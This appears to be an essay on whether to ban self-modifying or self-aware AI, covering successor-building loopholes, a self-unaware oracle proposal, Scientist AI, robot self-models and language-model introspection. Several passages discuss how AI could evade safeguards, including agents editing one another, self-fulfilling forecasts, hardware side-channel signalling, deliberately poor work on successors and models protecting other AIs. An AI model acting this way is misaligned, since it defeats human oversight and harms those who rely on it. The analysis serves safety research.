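Today's language models are evidence against the strongest version of this objection. A model with frozen weights can write software or explain a proof it has never seen, so an AI can be useful without changing its weights. But the model did most of its learning before its developer froze the weights, and it still adds to its context as it works. Its success therefore does not show that an AI can be useful without any learning.

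The usual reply is to exempt changes to beliefs and memories and restrict only structural changes. A regulator could also list safe changes and forbid the rest. Either approach would let the robot remember the closed bridge. But a new belief can change an agent's behavior as much as new code can. Suppose an assistant that checks invoices for fraud saves a note that one supplier's invoices are always genuine, and from then on pays that supplier without checking. Its program hasn't changed, but the safeguard no longer works for that supplier. An agent could also store instructions as if they were facts and then follow them, like the program that reads its orders from a file.

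A rule based on what a stored item does could deal with most of this. Designers could make the approval step a separate program that runs before every payment and never reads the assistant's notes. The check would then run regardless of what the assistant believed about the supplier. Protecting a safeguard is harder when it is a habit the model learned in training, such as reluctance to help with a crime, because nobody can separate the habit from the rest of the model and prevent changes to it.

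### Where a system ends

The word "itself" causes a different problem. An AI affects the world, which includes the computers that it and other AIs run on. Version A of an AI may never change its own code but still do something that leads to version B.

Suppose a company uses three agents and lets the first edit the second's program, the second edit the third's, and the third edit the first's. After one round, all three have changed and the group as a whole is improving itself, but no agent has modified itself. A law that forbade each AI to modify itself would not apply to any of them.

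The obvious repair is for the rule to name the parts it protects instead of referring to a self. It could, for example, require human approval before any AI system changes a deployed model's weights, the rules that reward it or the programs that check its actions. All three agents would break this rule, because it applies no matter which system makes the edit. Inspectors could check permissions on the relevant computers without deciding where one system ends and another begins.

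Even this repair covers only parts that already exist. A new model has new weights, which start out unprotected because someone still has to produce them.

### Helping to build a successor

The most serious objection to the proposal is that an AI that cannot change its own code can still help to write the next AI. A developer might ask its current model to write the new model's training code, design experiments or check the results. The model could do all of this without write access to any part of itself.

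The share of a company's code that a model writes would be a poor measure of how far the model had taken over the work. Code varies enormously in difficulty, and a person may have decided what the code should do, rejected two earlier attempts and corrected the third. The share also would not measure how much sooner the next model would be ready.

Simple arithmetic shows how a model can write most of a company's code without doubling its pace. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

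**1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)**

Suppose that writing code takes 30% of the time needed to develop a model, and AI makes it 10 times faster. The project then takes 0.7 + 0.03 = 0.73 of the original time, so it runs about 1.37 times as fast. Even if writing code took no time at all, the project would run only 1 / 0.7, or about 1.43, times as fast. To double the pace, AI would have to save half of the project's total time, which includes the time people spend choosing experiments and waiting for results. The 30% is an invented number, but faster coding alone cannot double the pace if coding takes less than half of the time. The pace could change quickly if AI also took over more of the research.

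Supporters of the restriction can say that people remain in charge of this process and can stop it. Employees, not the model, decide to train a successor, approve the code and release the result, just as the engineer in the earlier example could install code that the AI could only write.

How reassuring this is depends on how carefully those people review the changes. Suppose a team used to merge 1,000 lines of code a week and now merges 5,000, with the same number of reviewers. Each line gets a fifth of the attention it had before, unless the reviewers work longer or an AI does part of the reviewing. If they approve nearly everything because they lack the time to read it, the company still formally requires human approval but has left much of the decision to the model. A waiting period before a new model goes into use would help only if the reviewers used the extra time for review.

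Whether an AI wants a successor matters less when a developer assigns it to work on one than when it acts alone. Salib argues that an AI able to improve itself would have reason to fear any more capable system, including an improved version of itself. That might make it reluctant to rewrite itself. But if the developer has already decided to build the next model, the AI's reluctance would matter only if it refused the work or deliberately did it badly.

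### How much risk the rule would remove

The precautionary rule applied earlier to a ban on self-awareness also applies here, and the numbers are again invented. Suppose AI systems that improve themselves or each other have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, with a loss of 1,000 units. Of that 2%, 0.3 percentage points come from systems that change their own code while in use, 1.5 from successors, and 0.2 from routes that no rule would block.

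| Rule (illustrative numbers) | Risk left | Value of the reduction | Benefit given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| No write access to the running system | 1.7% | 3 units | 1 unit |
| No write access, and strict human review of AI work on successors | 0.7% | 13 units | 7 units |
| No write access, and no AI work on successors at all | 0.2% | 18 units | 26 units |

In this example, removing write access alone lowers the risk from 2% to 1.7%. Lowering it to 0.2% also requires a second rule that closes the successor route. Removing write access is still worthwhile on its own, because few people need a deployed chatbot to edit its own weights. The complete prohibition removes the most risk but fails the test, because it would also stop AI from speeding up useful research. The middle rule does best, with a net gain of 6 units.

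Different assumptions would change the ranking. If direct self-modification accounted for 1.5 points and successors for only 0.3, the first rule would be worth 15 units, and its supporters would be right to treat it as the main precaution. The choice between these rules depends mainly on which route someone thinks is more dangerous.

The rule might also lead a company that is forbidden to let a running system improve itself to use more of its models to build the next one. If this raised the risk from successors from 1.5 to 1.7 percentage points, the total risk would fall only from 2% to 1.9%. The first rule's benefit would then be 1 unit, equal to its downside.

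All these estimates depend on everyone obeying. Critics have long objected that a safe AI that never modifies itself would fall behind rivals that do, and that its safety would matter little once those rivals were in control. This is a strong argument against expecting one cautious company to solve the problem alone, but a much weaker one against a law that binds all developers, because no developer would then gain by breaking the law unless it could do so in secret. Some supporters would be content with a temporary rule and have suggested going without self-modifying AI for about a century. Even they accept that the delay would have drawbacks, and people would have to trust for all that time that nobody was cheating.

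## The proposal to build an AI with no model of itself

Inspectors would struggle to enforce a ban on self-aware AI because they cannot measure self-awareness reliably. An alternative is for engineers to leave it out of the design. *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, a blog post from July 2019, describes one way to try. In AI safety, an oracle is a system that answers questions and takes no other action. This one would answer from a model of the world that gave no special status to the oracle, its outputs or their effects. The author thought it would be safe, that developers could build it by continuing along known research paths, and that it could compete with any other type of AI. The author presented the post as brainstorming and conceded several points in the long exchange with critics that followed.

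### Asking for a cure for cancer

The oracle learns by predicting missing parts of its data, which might be everything on the internet. Given most of a sentence or a video, it fills in the rest, and it has to represent how the world works to do this well. One of the author's examples was a future descendant of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI.

Such a system can still contain facts about itself. If it runs on a supercomputer in Mexico and the newspapers report this, its world-model will include a supercomputer in Mexico that answers questions. But nothing in the model marks that machine as "me". Similarly, a man with amnesia could read a news story about a missing person without realising that he is that person. He would know several facts about himself but could not use them as self-knowledge.

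People could not ask this oracle directly for a cure for cancer, because it does not model itself as answering anyone. Instead, an ordinary program would search the world-model for the most likely scenario in which someone discovers a cure within ten years. The output might describe a university scientist who combines immune therapy X with blood therapy Y and finds that the combination cures all cancers. The program would write this to disk and stop. Human researchers would then try the combination.

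The scenario might be terrible. A plague that wiped out humanity would also end cancer, and the oracle might describe a therapy without mentioning that it kills the patient. The author suggests rejecting very improbable scenarios and asking follow-up questions, such as how the therapy affects lifespan or how it works in the cell. The answers might be wrong, but the author expects them not to be manipulative. These questions help only with dangers that somebody thinks to ask about.

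A second query, about curing Alzheimer's disease, is harder. By then newspapers have widely reported on the machine that cured cancer, so the most likely way for anyone to find a cure may be to consult the oracle in Mexico. To complete that scenario, the oracle has to predict what the oracle in Mexico would answer. It cannot do this exactly, because a full simulation of itself would have to contain another full simulation, and so on forever. It would use a rough model instead, and if that model wrongly portrayed the oracle as manipulative, the answer could contain manipulative advice. The author considered this extremely unlikely but recommended asking how a group with no access to AI oracles would find the cure.

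### Which link the design cuts

To influence people deliberately, a system has to know what it outputs and what effect that output has. For example, it has to know that it has just written a 0 into a certain part of memory, and that programmers who read that 0 behave differently from programmers who read a 1. It can connect its own choices to events in the world only if it has both kinds of knowledge.

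One commenter proposed preventing the system from learning about its own effects by excluding all information it had influenced from its data. The commenter was not optimistic, based on work at a company that sold advertising insights. The company removed personal details from its data before exporting the data to the European Union. The result met the legal standard, but staff later found they could still narrow any customer down to about three people. An oracle that had cured cancer would leave traces in far more data than one customer does.

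The design removes the oracle's knowledge of its own outputs. Engineers would label each variable as information about either the world or the system, and software would check that the two stay separate, much as many programming languages prevent adding a name to a price. The world-model could then contain every effect of the oracle without any record that the oracle caused it. This makes the task a problem in computer security, where engineers have more experience.

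But such a check only controls what information enters the world-model. In a neural network, the world-model is spread across the weights, and nothing marks which of them represent the system itself. The check could prove that the oracle never received its own activity logs, but it could not rule out that the oracle had worked out the same facts from the news. The author admitted not yet knowing how to program the separation, or whether a strong world-model could be built with it.

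### Selection and foresight

The argument for the oracle's safety depends on a distinction between two kinds of optimization. Bacteria optimize by selection, in which chance mutations become more common if they help. People can also optimize by foresight, choosing an action because they predict that it will work. The proposal calls these Level-1 and Level-2 optimization.

If a disaster takes ten steps and each has a 1 in 100 chance of happening at random, the chance of all ten happening in a row is 1 in 10²⁰. A planner can foresee the whole sequence and carry it out on the first attempt. Selection can produce the same sequence only if each step is rewarded on its own, and it then needs about 100 tries per step, or 1,000 in all. The disasters people fear most from AI, such as a program that takes over the power grid so that nobody can switch it off, mostly consist of steps that bring no reward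 until the end.

In the author's view, foresight about the physical world requires both a world-model and the knowledge that one's own computation affects that world. A chess program has neither. It plans many moves ahead, but only within the game, and even a brilliant move is physically just a few transistors switching. The oracle has an excellent world-model, so the case for its safety depends entirely on its not knowing that its own computation affects the world.

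Critics doubted that selection was so harmless. Evolution has no awareness of itself, yet it has produced organisms that preserve themselves and has become more efficient at producing new ones. Competition between oracles might work the same way. Suppose 10 of 100 oracles happen to exaggerate the value of forecasting projects. If funders close 10% of those oracles each year and 50% of the others, about 7 that exaggerate and 11 that don't will remain after three years. The share that exaggerate will have risen from 10% to 39%, although no oracle planned it. The author replied that engineers also copy the features of cameras they like and nobody worries about that, but a critic pointed out that cameras don't learn.

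The author then asked for a catastrophe that an AI could cause without foresight about the real world. One critic imagined a program designed only to fill memory with zeros. It finds a security flaw by chance and overwrites other programs' memory, then floods networks with traffic because the replies contain zeros, and eventually generates enough radiation to kill all life on Earth. The critic conceded that this takes a lot of luck. The early steps are plausible because each produces more zeros, so selection could find them one at a time. The step to lethal radiation is much less convincing. The same critic recalled a real program that had no information about its rivals on the same computer but won a competition by taking so much memory that they could not run. A system with no self-knowledge can therefore cause ordinary accidents, some of them serious, but nobody in the exchange described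 a convincing way for one to cause a global catastrophe.

Critics also objected that a program is never separate from the world, because its hardware gives off heat, noise and radio waves that a learning process might find a use for. One worried that a computer disconnected from every network might still learn to signal to a nearby phone by varying the sound of its fan. The author replied that such effects would be accidental, because a calculation that matters inside the program has no particular significance outside it. This reply is persuasive for a chess program but less so for a system that has learned how fans and phones work, unless that system really does lack self-knowledge.

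### Whether a self-model would appear anyway

One critic agreed that a self-unaware oracle would probably be safe but thought that nobody knew how to build one. A predictor does better if it accounts for its own influence on events, so training might produce an unintended self-model. Nobody could tell in advance whether it would.

The author originally counted any fixed computation without further inputs as self-unaware, but withdrew this because it did not fit the definition used in the rest of the post. The post also described a hypothetical computer with unlimited power that searches all possible prediction programs for the simplest one that fits the data. The author had assumed that the selected program would contain no self-model, but later accepted that this was not obvious. We can understand how a search works without knowing what is inside the program it selects. Modern training has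 the same problem, since engineers understand the procedure that adjusts a network's weights far better than the network it produces.

*Predictions & Self-awareness* argues that a predictor would not recognise itself. On this account, animals that recognise themselves in a mirror do so by matching the reflection to an evolved, inborn sense of self. A predictor has no inborn sense of self, so it should treat descriptions of itself in its data like descriptions of anything else.

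*The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (John_Maxwell, 2019) argued along similar lines and offered a prize for good objections. One respondent argued that a predictor that models itself stores information about its method twice, in the machinery that makes predictions and in its description of that machinery. Because training tends to favour simpler models, it may merge the two, and the merged version would be a kind of self. John_Maxwell answered that a predictor could share the machinery without recognising itself in the description, just as an office worker may assume that every stapler works the same way without believing that they are all one stapler.

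This answer shows that a self-model is not inevitable, but a safety case needs some assurance that it is absent. *A case for LLMs as self predictors* gives another reason to expect a self-model. A system that has to predict other agents may also need to predict itself, because those agents are predicting it. Today's chatbots, which are broadly descendants of GPT-2, have some self-knowledge. This counts against the original proposal but isn't decisive, because developers give chatbots further training that teaches them to describe themselves.

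### Prophecies without a self

An oracle can influence events even if it never recognises itself. *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, a post from January 2023, warns that scoring an oracle on accuracy gives it an incentive to make the world more predictable. A bank shows how this could happen. If the oracle publishes a 5% chance of failure, customers stay calm and the chance really is 5%. If it publishes 99%, customers rush to withdraw their money and the chance really is 99%. Both forecasts are correct. A common way to score forecasts is by squared error, and when a forecast p equals the true probability, the expected error is

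**p(1 − p)**

This gives 0.0475 for the calm forecast and 0.0099 for the alarming one. Lower is better, so the forecast that destroys the bank scores better. If developers kept training the oracle on the results of its published forecasts, it could drift towards alarming forecasts without any concept of "me".

*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* describes another way an oracle could make self-fulfilling prophecies, through belief in exceptionally good predictors. If the oracle predicts that a famous forecaster will announce a bank run and that the public will believe it, the oracle will predict the run too. The forecaster may be the oracle itself, even if the oracle doesn't recognize the description as its own.

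One critic of John_Maxwell's post accepted that a model would probably not learn to exploit its own influence if developers trained it only on data it could not affect and then froze it. This supports controlling how a system changes, regardless of what it knows about itself.

*Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, published within weeks, in August 2019, moved in the same direction. It replaced its author's earlier oracle proposal and called self-unawareness "entirely unnecessary". Developers would instead choose all the training data in advance and lock the world-model after training. The system would only answer questions, and people would only ask about imaginary worlds without advanced AI. The post argued that ordinary training corrects a model for past mistakes and so does not push it to make future data easier to predict. Its author later became less confident of that argument,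 and later still lost enthusiasm for the whole approach. A commenter on the post had also pointed out that any system able to say how to cure Alzheimer's must be searching for answers in some form, and that a search may find an answer that looks good only because of an error in the world-model.

### Removing goals instead

One critic of the original oracle thought that self-awareness was the wrong target, because what makes a system dangerous is choosing actions according to their predicted consequences. Adding the sentence "I am running on this computer" to a predictor's memory would not make it choose actions this way, and a system that already does so is an agent with or without the sentence. The author found this reasonable but remained unsure what would happen once a system included itself in its own models.

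Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal, and his co-authors later based a proposal on much the same idea. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that dangerous agency requires intelligence, goals and affordances, meaning ways of acting on the world. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would be intelligent but have no goals and only very limited affordances. A self-model is not among the three requirements, so the case for Scientist AI does not depend on proving that the system has no self-knowledge. The paper acknowledges that agency might still arise in subtle, unintended ways.

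The core of the design is a Predictor that estimates how probable a claim is, given the evidence. If a drug has a 10% chance of working, and a positive trial is four times as likely for a drug that works as for one that doesn't, a positive trial should raise the estimate to about 31%. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a press release from the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, says the Predictor learns during training to distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true". If a shop owner writes online that the shop's reviews are all fair, the Predictor should treat this as something the owner wrote and infer why the owner wrote it. A model that imitates text might learn to write the same thing. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that imitating human drives may explain some current misbehaviour, such as models breaking safety rules to protect other AIs.

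The second feature is consequence invariance, which means that training never rewards the Predictor for what its answers cause. In the bank example, training would not reward it for starting a panic. This addresses the incentive directly, whether or not the Predictor can recognise its own forecasts in the news.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, 2026) gives a mathematical argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. To cause serious harm, the Predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. Such patterns are rare before training starts, and nothing in the training directly rewards them. As a simplified example, suppose the Predictor would have to be wrong about 20 dangers, with an even chance of error on each. If the errors are independent, the chance of making all 20 is about 1 in a million, but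 it could be far higher if one false belief, such as too much faith in a particular safety device, caused them all. The argument therefore relies on assumptions about how training works and how rare dangerous Predictors are, and a real network might not satisfy them.

This theoretical case is more precise than the one for the self-unaware oracle, but a proof is not experimental evidence that a powerful Predictor would behave as intended. LawZero announced a mathematical framework in July 2026, and in September *AI Safety* was still discussing Scientist AI as a set of design requirements that need independent verification and operational controls.

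In the wider system, separate, inspectable code runs web searches and other tools, and a guardrail withholds answers that the Predictor judges too risky. The Predictor can also supervise an agent. If the agent proposes to install a software patch, the Predictor forecasts the patch's likely effects before anyone approves the installation. Bengio acknowledges that the guarantees concern goals that arise inside the Predictor and do not stop people from using it as part of an agent.

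### The cost in ability

A system can suggest a drug, forecast an election or find the mistake in a proof without knowing that it is acting. The answer is equally useful whoever produced it. The oracle could even help to improve itself if people showed it a description of its design and asked how scientists might make such a system better. People would have to build the improved version, so this is the same successor route that a ban on self-modification leaves open. They would also need to check that the new system was still self-unaware.

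A system needs information about its own actions when its next step depends on what it has just done. A robot reaching for a cup has to determine whether the cup moved because its own gripper touched it or because a person picked it up. An assistant arranging a meeting must keep track of which invitations it has already sent. If a test fails after a coding agent edits a program, the agent has to identify which changes were its own to undo the right one.

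A person could carry out each step and report the result to an oracle, but this would be slow. If a software repair takes 200 rounds of editing and testing, and a person needs two minutes per round to pass messages back and forth, the job takes almost seven hours. An agent that needs five seconds per round would finish in about 17 minutes. The author accepted that the oracle needs a human in the loop and could see no way to combine it with reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns from the rewards. Giving the oracle actions of its own would not help either, because the author expected a self-unaware agent to start modelling itself immediately and to adjust its behaviour to that model in unpredictable ways.

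Even an oracle that only answers questions might lose some accuracy without a model of itself. The August post suggested that a system can build a better world-model if it knows how it formed its beliefs. If it learned a drug's dose from a single web page that later turned out to be a hoax, a record of the source would let it correct the mistake.

One critic doubted that non-agents would keep anyone safe for long, because agents are so useful. The critic argued that once a company has a powerful model of the world, somebody will soon use it to build an agent. The author agreed that the temptation would never go away, but hoped people would use the oracle to design a safe agent before somebody else built a dangerous one.

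## Robots that learn about their own bodies by experiment

To reach for a cup, a robot needs the position of its own hand. Engineers usually give it a mathematical model of its body for this purpose, with the length of every part and the position of every joint. These models take a lot of work to build, and *Learning High-Fidelity Robot Self-Model with Articulated 3D Gaussian Splatting* (2025) points out that they tend to become less accurate over time because of wear, faulty joints and unexpected damage. Alternatively, the robot can learn its shape by moving and recording what happens. Roboticists have used this kind of self-exploration for two decades.

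### Sixteen movements

In 2006 Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson, then at Cornell University, presented a four-legged robot that worked out its own structure. It had eight motorized joints and two sensors that measured the tilt of its main body. Its program assumed that the body consisted of eight parts lying in one plane, but had no information about how they were connected. It learned this in a loop:

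1. The robot makes a movement, at first a random one, and records how its body tilts.
2. The program produces 15 candidate models of the body, each a simple simulation, and adjusts them to fit the recordings so far.
3. It searches for a new movement on which the candidates' predictions disagree most.
4. The robot makes that movement, and the cycle repeats until it has made 16.
5. The program takes the most accurate candidate and searches in simulation for a way of walking, which the real robot then uses.

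The third step makes this an experiment. Suppose three candidates predict tilts of 5, 6 and 5 degrees for one movement, and 2, 14 and 25 degrees for another. The first movement would hardly help the robot choose between them. If the robot makes the second movement and measures 13 degrees, the second candidate is clearly the best of the three.

The researchers compared this method with two versions that moved at random, giving all three the same number of movements and about the same computing time. In 30 runs each, the version that chose its movements found the correct layout 13 times, and the random versions 7 and 8 times. The robot had no way to check its answer directly, but runs whose candidates agreed with one another tended to be more accurate. The researchers therefore used the model from the run with the most agreement for the walking tests. The resulting gaits carried the real robot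 forward, though not always as far as the model predicted.

Then they removed the lower part of one leg. The program kept the layout it had found and re-estimated the size of each part. The damaged leg was 9.7 cm long, and after 16 more movements the program's estimate was off by 2.2 cm on average, compared with 4.6 and 5.6 cm for the random versions. The robot used the revised model to find a different gait and kept moving forward. Recovering by physical trial and error, without a model of the body, generally took hundreds or thousands of tests.

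### Learning from video

Lipson's later group at Columbia University replaced the stick-figure simulations with neural networks that learn from images. Its 2022 version was accurate to about one percent of the robot's workspace, according to the group's Creative Machines Lab page, but it needed five calibrated depth cameras. In *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*, Hu, Lin and Lipson (2023) used only one ordinary camera. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2025.

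Their robot was an arm with four joints. It moved at random while the camera took 12,000 small pictures, and the researchers kept 2,000 of these for testing. Given the joint angles and any point in space, the network estimates whether the arm occupies that point and whether the camera can see it. A program combines many such estimates into a predicted silhouette, compares it with the real one and corrects the network. The researchers did not give the network the arm's length. Using the finished self-model, which took up only 333 kilobytes, the arm traced a spiral and steered around obstacles, although the researchers had to supply the obstacles' positions.

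To imitate damage, Hu and colleagues fitted the arm with a bent, 3D-printed part. The arm in the camera image no longer matched the predicted one, which showed that something was wrong. They then retrained the self-model on between 10 and 10,000 new pictures, and the mismatch shrank. In the 2023 version of the study, they measured recovery by this improvement in the predicted images, which is weaker evidence than a damaged robot walking again.

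Chen and Tan (2026) similarly point out in *Analytic Robot Self-Model* that a good match to images does not prove that a self-model has the joints right. Their self-model works out the axis of each joint explicitly, so a control program can use it in calculations. When they tried it on a real six-joint arm, half of its predictions put the arm's tip within 6.4 mm of its true position. The standard model that engineers supply had a median error of 11.7 mm on the same arm, even after calibration.

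Learned models may matter even more for bodies that engineers find hard to describe. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology controlled a soft robotic hand that contained no sensors. The system relied on a single camera that filmed the hand as it moved, according to MIT CSAIL's *Robots that know themselves*.

All these robots could assume that the body in the picture was theirs, but a humanoid in a busy room cannot. In *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave a 29-joint humanoid its own joint readings and the outlines of two bodies, without labelling which body was its own. The readings should match one body in a picture from the same moment, but usually neither body in a picture from another moment. Training rewarded the system for pairing each set of readings with the picture from the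 same moment, which it could do reliably only by identifying the body that moved with its joints.

It chose correctly in more than 99.5% of test pictures, both those with a person and simulated ones with an identical robot. The researchers gave the same task to two leading general-purpose models, without special training. GPT-5.5 was right 43% of the time with a person and 62% with another robot. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 63% and 59% of the time, respectively. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

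The humanoid then learned a three-dimensional model of the body it had identified. When the researchers deliberately gave it the wrong body in some of the training pictures, the self-model included faint patches where the other body stood. A robot with that fault might treat the space around a bystander as part of itself. With correct training, the humanoid brought its hand within 100 mm of a small lamp in 44 of 50 attempts. When the lamp stood behind a board with a round hole in it, 10 of 14 attempts succeeded. These are good results for a machine that started with no description of its body, but the failure rate is too high for an arm working next to people. The self-model also covers only shape, not weight or balance, so the researchers had to hold the robot up while it copied a person's whole-body movements.

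In *Robust Visual Embodiment*, Rezvani, Mahmood and Chhabra (2025) found that blurred or noisy images and cluttered backgrounds made existing camera-based systems considerably worse at modelling themselves, planning movements and recovering from damage. Cleaning up the images and separating the robot from its background restored most of the performance.

### What changes and what stays the same

It is tempting to describe these robots as machines that rewrite themselves. In fact they rewrite a small and definite part of themselves.

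| Robot | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, 2006 | Candidate models of the body, the best model, the gait | The program that builds and compares models, the kinds of body it can consider, the goal of moving forward |
| Arm with one camera | The weights of the self-model, and the movements planned with it | The network's design, the training procedure, the tasks people set |

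Both robots update a description of their bodies and then move differently. The four-legged robot stores this description as an explicit simulation, while the arm stores it as the weights of a neural network. A law that barred AI systems from changing their own weights would prevent the arm from updating its self-model by itself but would not affect the four-legged robot, although the two updates serve the same purpose. A law that barred changes to program code would affect neither robot.

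A rule that a robot "cannot modify itself" also leaves unclear whether changes to its body count. One recent controller learns in simulation when to break parts off a robot's body, and then moves what remains. Removing parts can help the robot travel better, but it is irreversible. The controller could still remove them with its code and weights locked.

As with the three agents that edit one another, the rule has to specify which parts it protects. A factory could let a robot arm revise its planned movements and its model of its own shape, but deny it write access to its speed limit, its emergency stop and the program that does the learning.

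Even then, a safeguard may depend on the self-model, which the robot is free to revise. Suppose a robot arm must stay 10 cm away from people and uses its self-model to calculate the distance. If it picks up a tool that sticks out 15 cm and the self-model doesn't include the tool, the tool can hit someone while the software still reports a safe distance, even though the programmed limit hasn't changed. Freezing the self-model would make this accident more likely, because the robot could never add the tool to it. A bad update could cause the same accident, for example by recording the arm as shorter than it is. The sensible protection is a second safeguard that does not use the self-model, such as a contact sensor that cuts the power.

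### What a ban on self-exploration would cost

A general ban would forbid the basic method in all these experiments, in which a robot moves to learn about its own body. It would cover both the camera arm's random movements and the four-legged robot's carefully chosen ones.

The 2006 comparison suggests that even a narrow ban would make robots less accurate at assessing their own damage. If the law had allowed robots to learn from random movements but not to choose movements for what they would reveal, the four-legged robot would have had to use one of the random versions, and its average error about the damaged leg would have been at least twice as large.

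Damaged robots can also recover by searching directly for a way of moving that works, without first modelling their bodies. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) contrasts these methods with self-modelling. They often assume that the damaged robot still behaves much like a simulation of the undamaged one, whereas self-modelling can handle very large changes. Switching to them would not get around a ban on self-exploration, because a robot that tries out several gaits to see which still works is testing its own abilities.

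People could measure a damaged robot and update its model by hand fairly easily in a factory, but much less easily in a collapsed building. In Columbia Engineering's *Robots Learn How to Move By Watching Themselves*, Lipson argues that people cannot keep repairing and adjusting robots that take on critical work. His co-author Yuhang Hu gives the example of a welding arm in a car factory that gets knocked out of line, detects the misalignment, corrects its movements and carries on.

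That example is mostly about saving time and money. The benefit to safety comes earlier, when the robot notices the damage. A robot that has a bent arm but still uses its old self-model will put its hand, and whatever it is holding, in the wrong place. If it compares what it expects to see with what it sees, it can stop before it hits anyone. It needs a self-model to do this but does not need to revise it, so even a strict ban on self-modification could allow this check. Only recovery requires the robot to change its self-model. None of these studies measured injuries, so the size of the safety benefit is unknown, but it is hard to see how a robot could work safely among people with an inaccurate model of where its arms are.

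Exploration can also be dangerous. The four-legged robot's program chose movements by how much they would reveal about its body, without accounting for what might be nearby. A large industrial arm that did the same could hurt somebody. Making the robot explore slowly and in an empty space addresses this danger while still letting it learn about its body.

A ban might also be hard to apply to robots that nobody designed to model themselves. *Evidence of an Emergent "Self" in Continual Robot Learning* (Jhunjhunwala, Goldfeder and Lipson, 2026) compared robots that learned one task with robots that kept learning different ones. The second group's networks developed a part that stayed much more stable than the rest. Damaging this part made performance worse, and preserving it helped the robots adapt. The researchers call it a "self" because it persists, which is a loose use of the word. It might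 only hold facts about the body that are useful in every task, but that would still be a kind of self-model, and it would have appeared as a by-product of ordinary training.

### Why a robot's body is a special case

In a Columbia Engineering article, Lipson called self-modelling "a primitive form of self-awareness". If he is right, these robots are a good counterexample to the claim that every self-aware machine is dangerous, but they are much weaker evidence about an AI agent with broad knowledge and software tools.

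The four-legged robot's candidate models were all arrangements of eight body parts, and its only actions were to set its joint angles. It could never have discovered that it was being tested, because none of those models could represent a tester. An agent that explores its situation with software tools, by contrast, may learn who supervises it or how they score its work.

The exploration also differs in purpose. The robot looked only for disagreement between models of its body, as engineers had programmed it to do. An agent with a general task may decide for itself what to find out, and finding a way around a safeguard could help it finish the task.

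People can also check what the robot has learned by measuring its leg and comparing the result with the self-model. They have no comparable way to measure an agent's knowledge of its situation.

GPT-5.5 and Gemini did poorly on the humanoid's task, which suggests that knowledge of a body and broad knowledge of the world can develop separately. Experience with one is therefore a weak guide to the risks of the other. But the two may not stay separate. Bongard, quoted in an article on Columbia Engineering's website, suggests that a robot able to model itself easily could go on to model other things, including other robots and autonomous cars. Chen and colleagues see telling oneself from others as a foundation for imitation, cooperation and eventually inferring what other people think. A robot that could infer people's thoughts would have some of the knowledge it needs to deceive them, and a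 safety test of its body model would not detect that knowledge.

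## Language models that can describe themselves but cannot edit their weights

A robot's self-model covers little more than the shape of its body, while a language model can know how it tends to behave, some of what is happening inside it, and whether someone is testing it. But its weights stay fixed after deployment. It is therefore the closest existing system to the kind that supporters of a ban on self-modification would permit.

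In many experiments on this kind of self-knowledge, researchers retrained the models or altered their internal activity. The models could not make these changes themselves, only answer questions about them.

### Describing a habit learned from examples

In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues asked whether a model could describe behaviour it had learned only from examples. They fine-tuned models, which means they trained finished models a little further on new material. In one experiment, the material showed choices between a smaller, certain reward and a 50% chance of a large one, and the model learned to choose the gamble. When the researchers later asked the model about itself, without showing it any of its choices, it could say that it preferred risk. They also trained models to write insecure code, and to play a game in which the model tries to get another player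 to say a secret word without saying it first. These models could also describe what they had learned.

The training examples demonstrated each habit but never described it, so the models cannot have copied their descriptions from those examples.

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, asked how little training it takes to produce this ability. They used adapters, small sets of added numbers that adjust a model without changing its original weights. For a block of d × k weights, an adapter of rank r has r(d + k) numbers to train. A 4,000 by 4,000 block holds 16 million weights, but the smallest possible adapter for it, of rank 1, has 8,000 numbers. The researchers attached a rank-1 adapter to a single layer of each model and compared it with rank-32 adapters attached throughout the model.

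| Habit learned | Model | Self-aware answers, smallest adapter | Self-aware answers, larger adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking financial risks | Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 100% |
| Writing insecure code | Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B | 85% | 82% |
| Getting someone to say "ring" | Gemma-2-27B | 66% | 72% |
| Getting someone to say "spring" | Gemma-2-27B | 56% | 68% |

The figures for the smallest adapter come from whichever layer worked best, so they are slightly inflated. Even so, the ability clearly needs very little training. The researchers also got about the same results without an adapter or any change to the weights. They added a steering vector, which is a single fixed list of numbers, to the model's internal activity as it processed text.

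This makes self-awareness harder to prohibit. A company that fine-tunes a model for a narrow task might give it this kind of self-knowledge by accident, and an outsider with a copy of the weights could add it on purpose. However, the self-knowledge was also narrow. When Bozoukov and colleagues applied the vector for financial risk to the questions about insecure code, only about 20% of answers counted as self-aware, and about 10% did in the reverse test. They suggest that models may adopt separate "self-aware personas" instead of developing a single self-awareness.

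A model could also describe its habits accurately without examining anything. If one vector pushes it towards risk in general, it will choose risky gambles and also answer "risk" when asked whether it prefers risk or safety. That answer would be true, and it would change if the habit changed.

### Telling self-knowledge from repetition

Language models learn from an enormous amount of text in which people describe their own thoughts, so they can imitate such descriptions whether or not they are true. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets out four conditions that a model's description of its internal state must meet before it counts as introspection:

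1. The description is accurate.
2. It depends on the state it describes, so a different state would have led to a different description.
3. That dependence is internal. The model has not simply read its own earlier output and drawn a conclusion.
4. The model registers the state as its own state before putting it into words. If researchers stimulate a model so that it wants to say "love", and it answers "I am thinking about love", the impulse may simply have come out at the end of a stock phrase.

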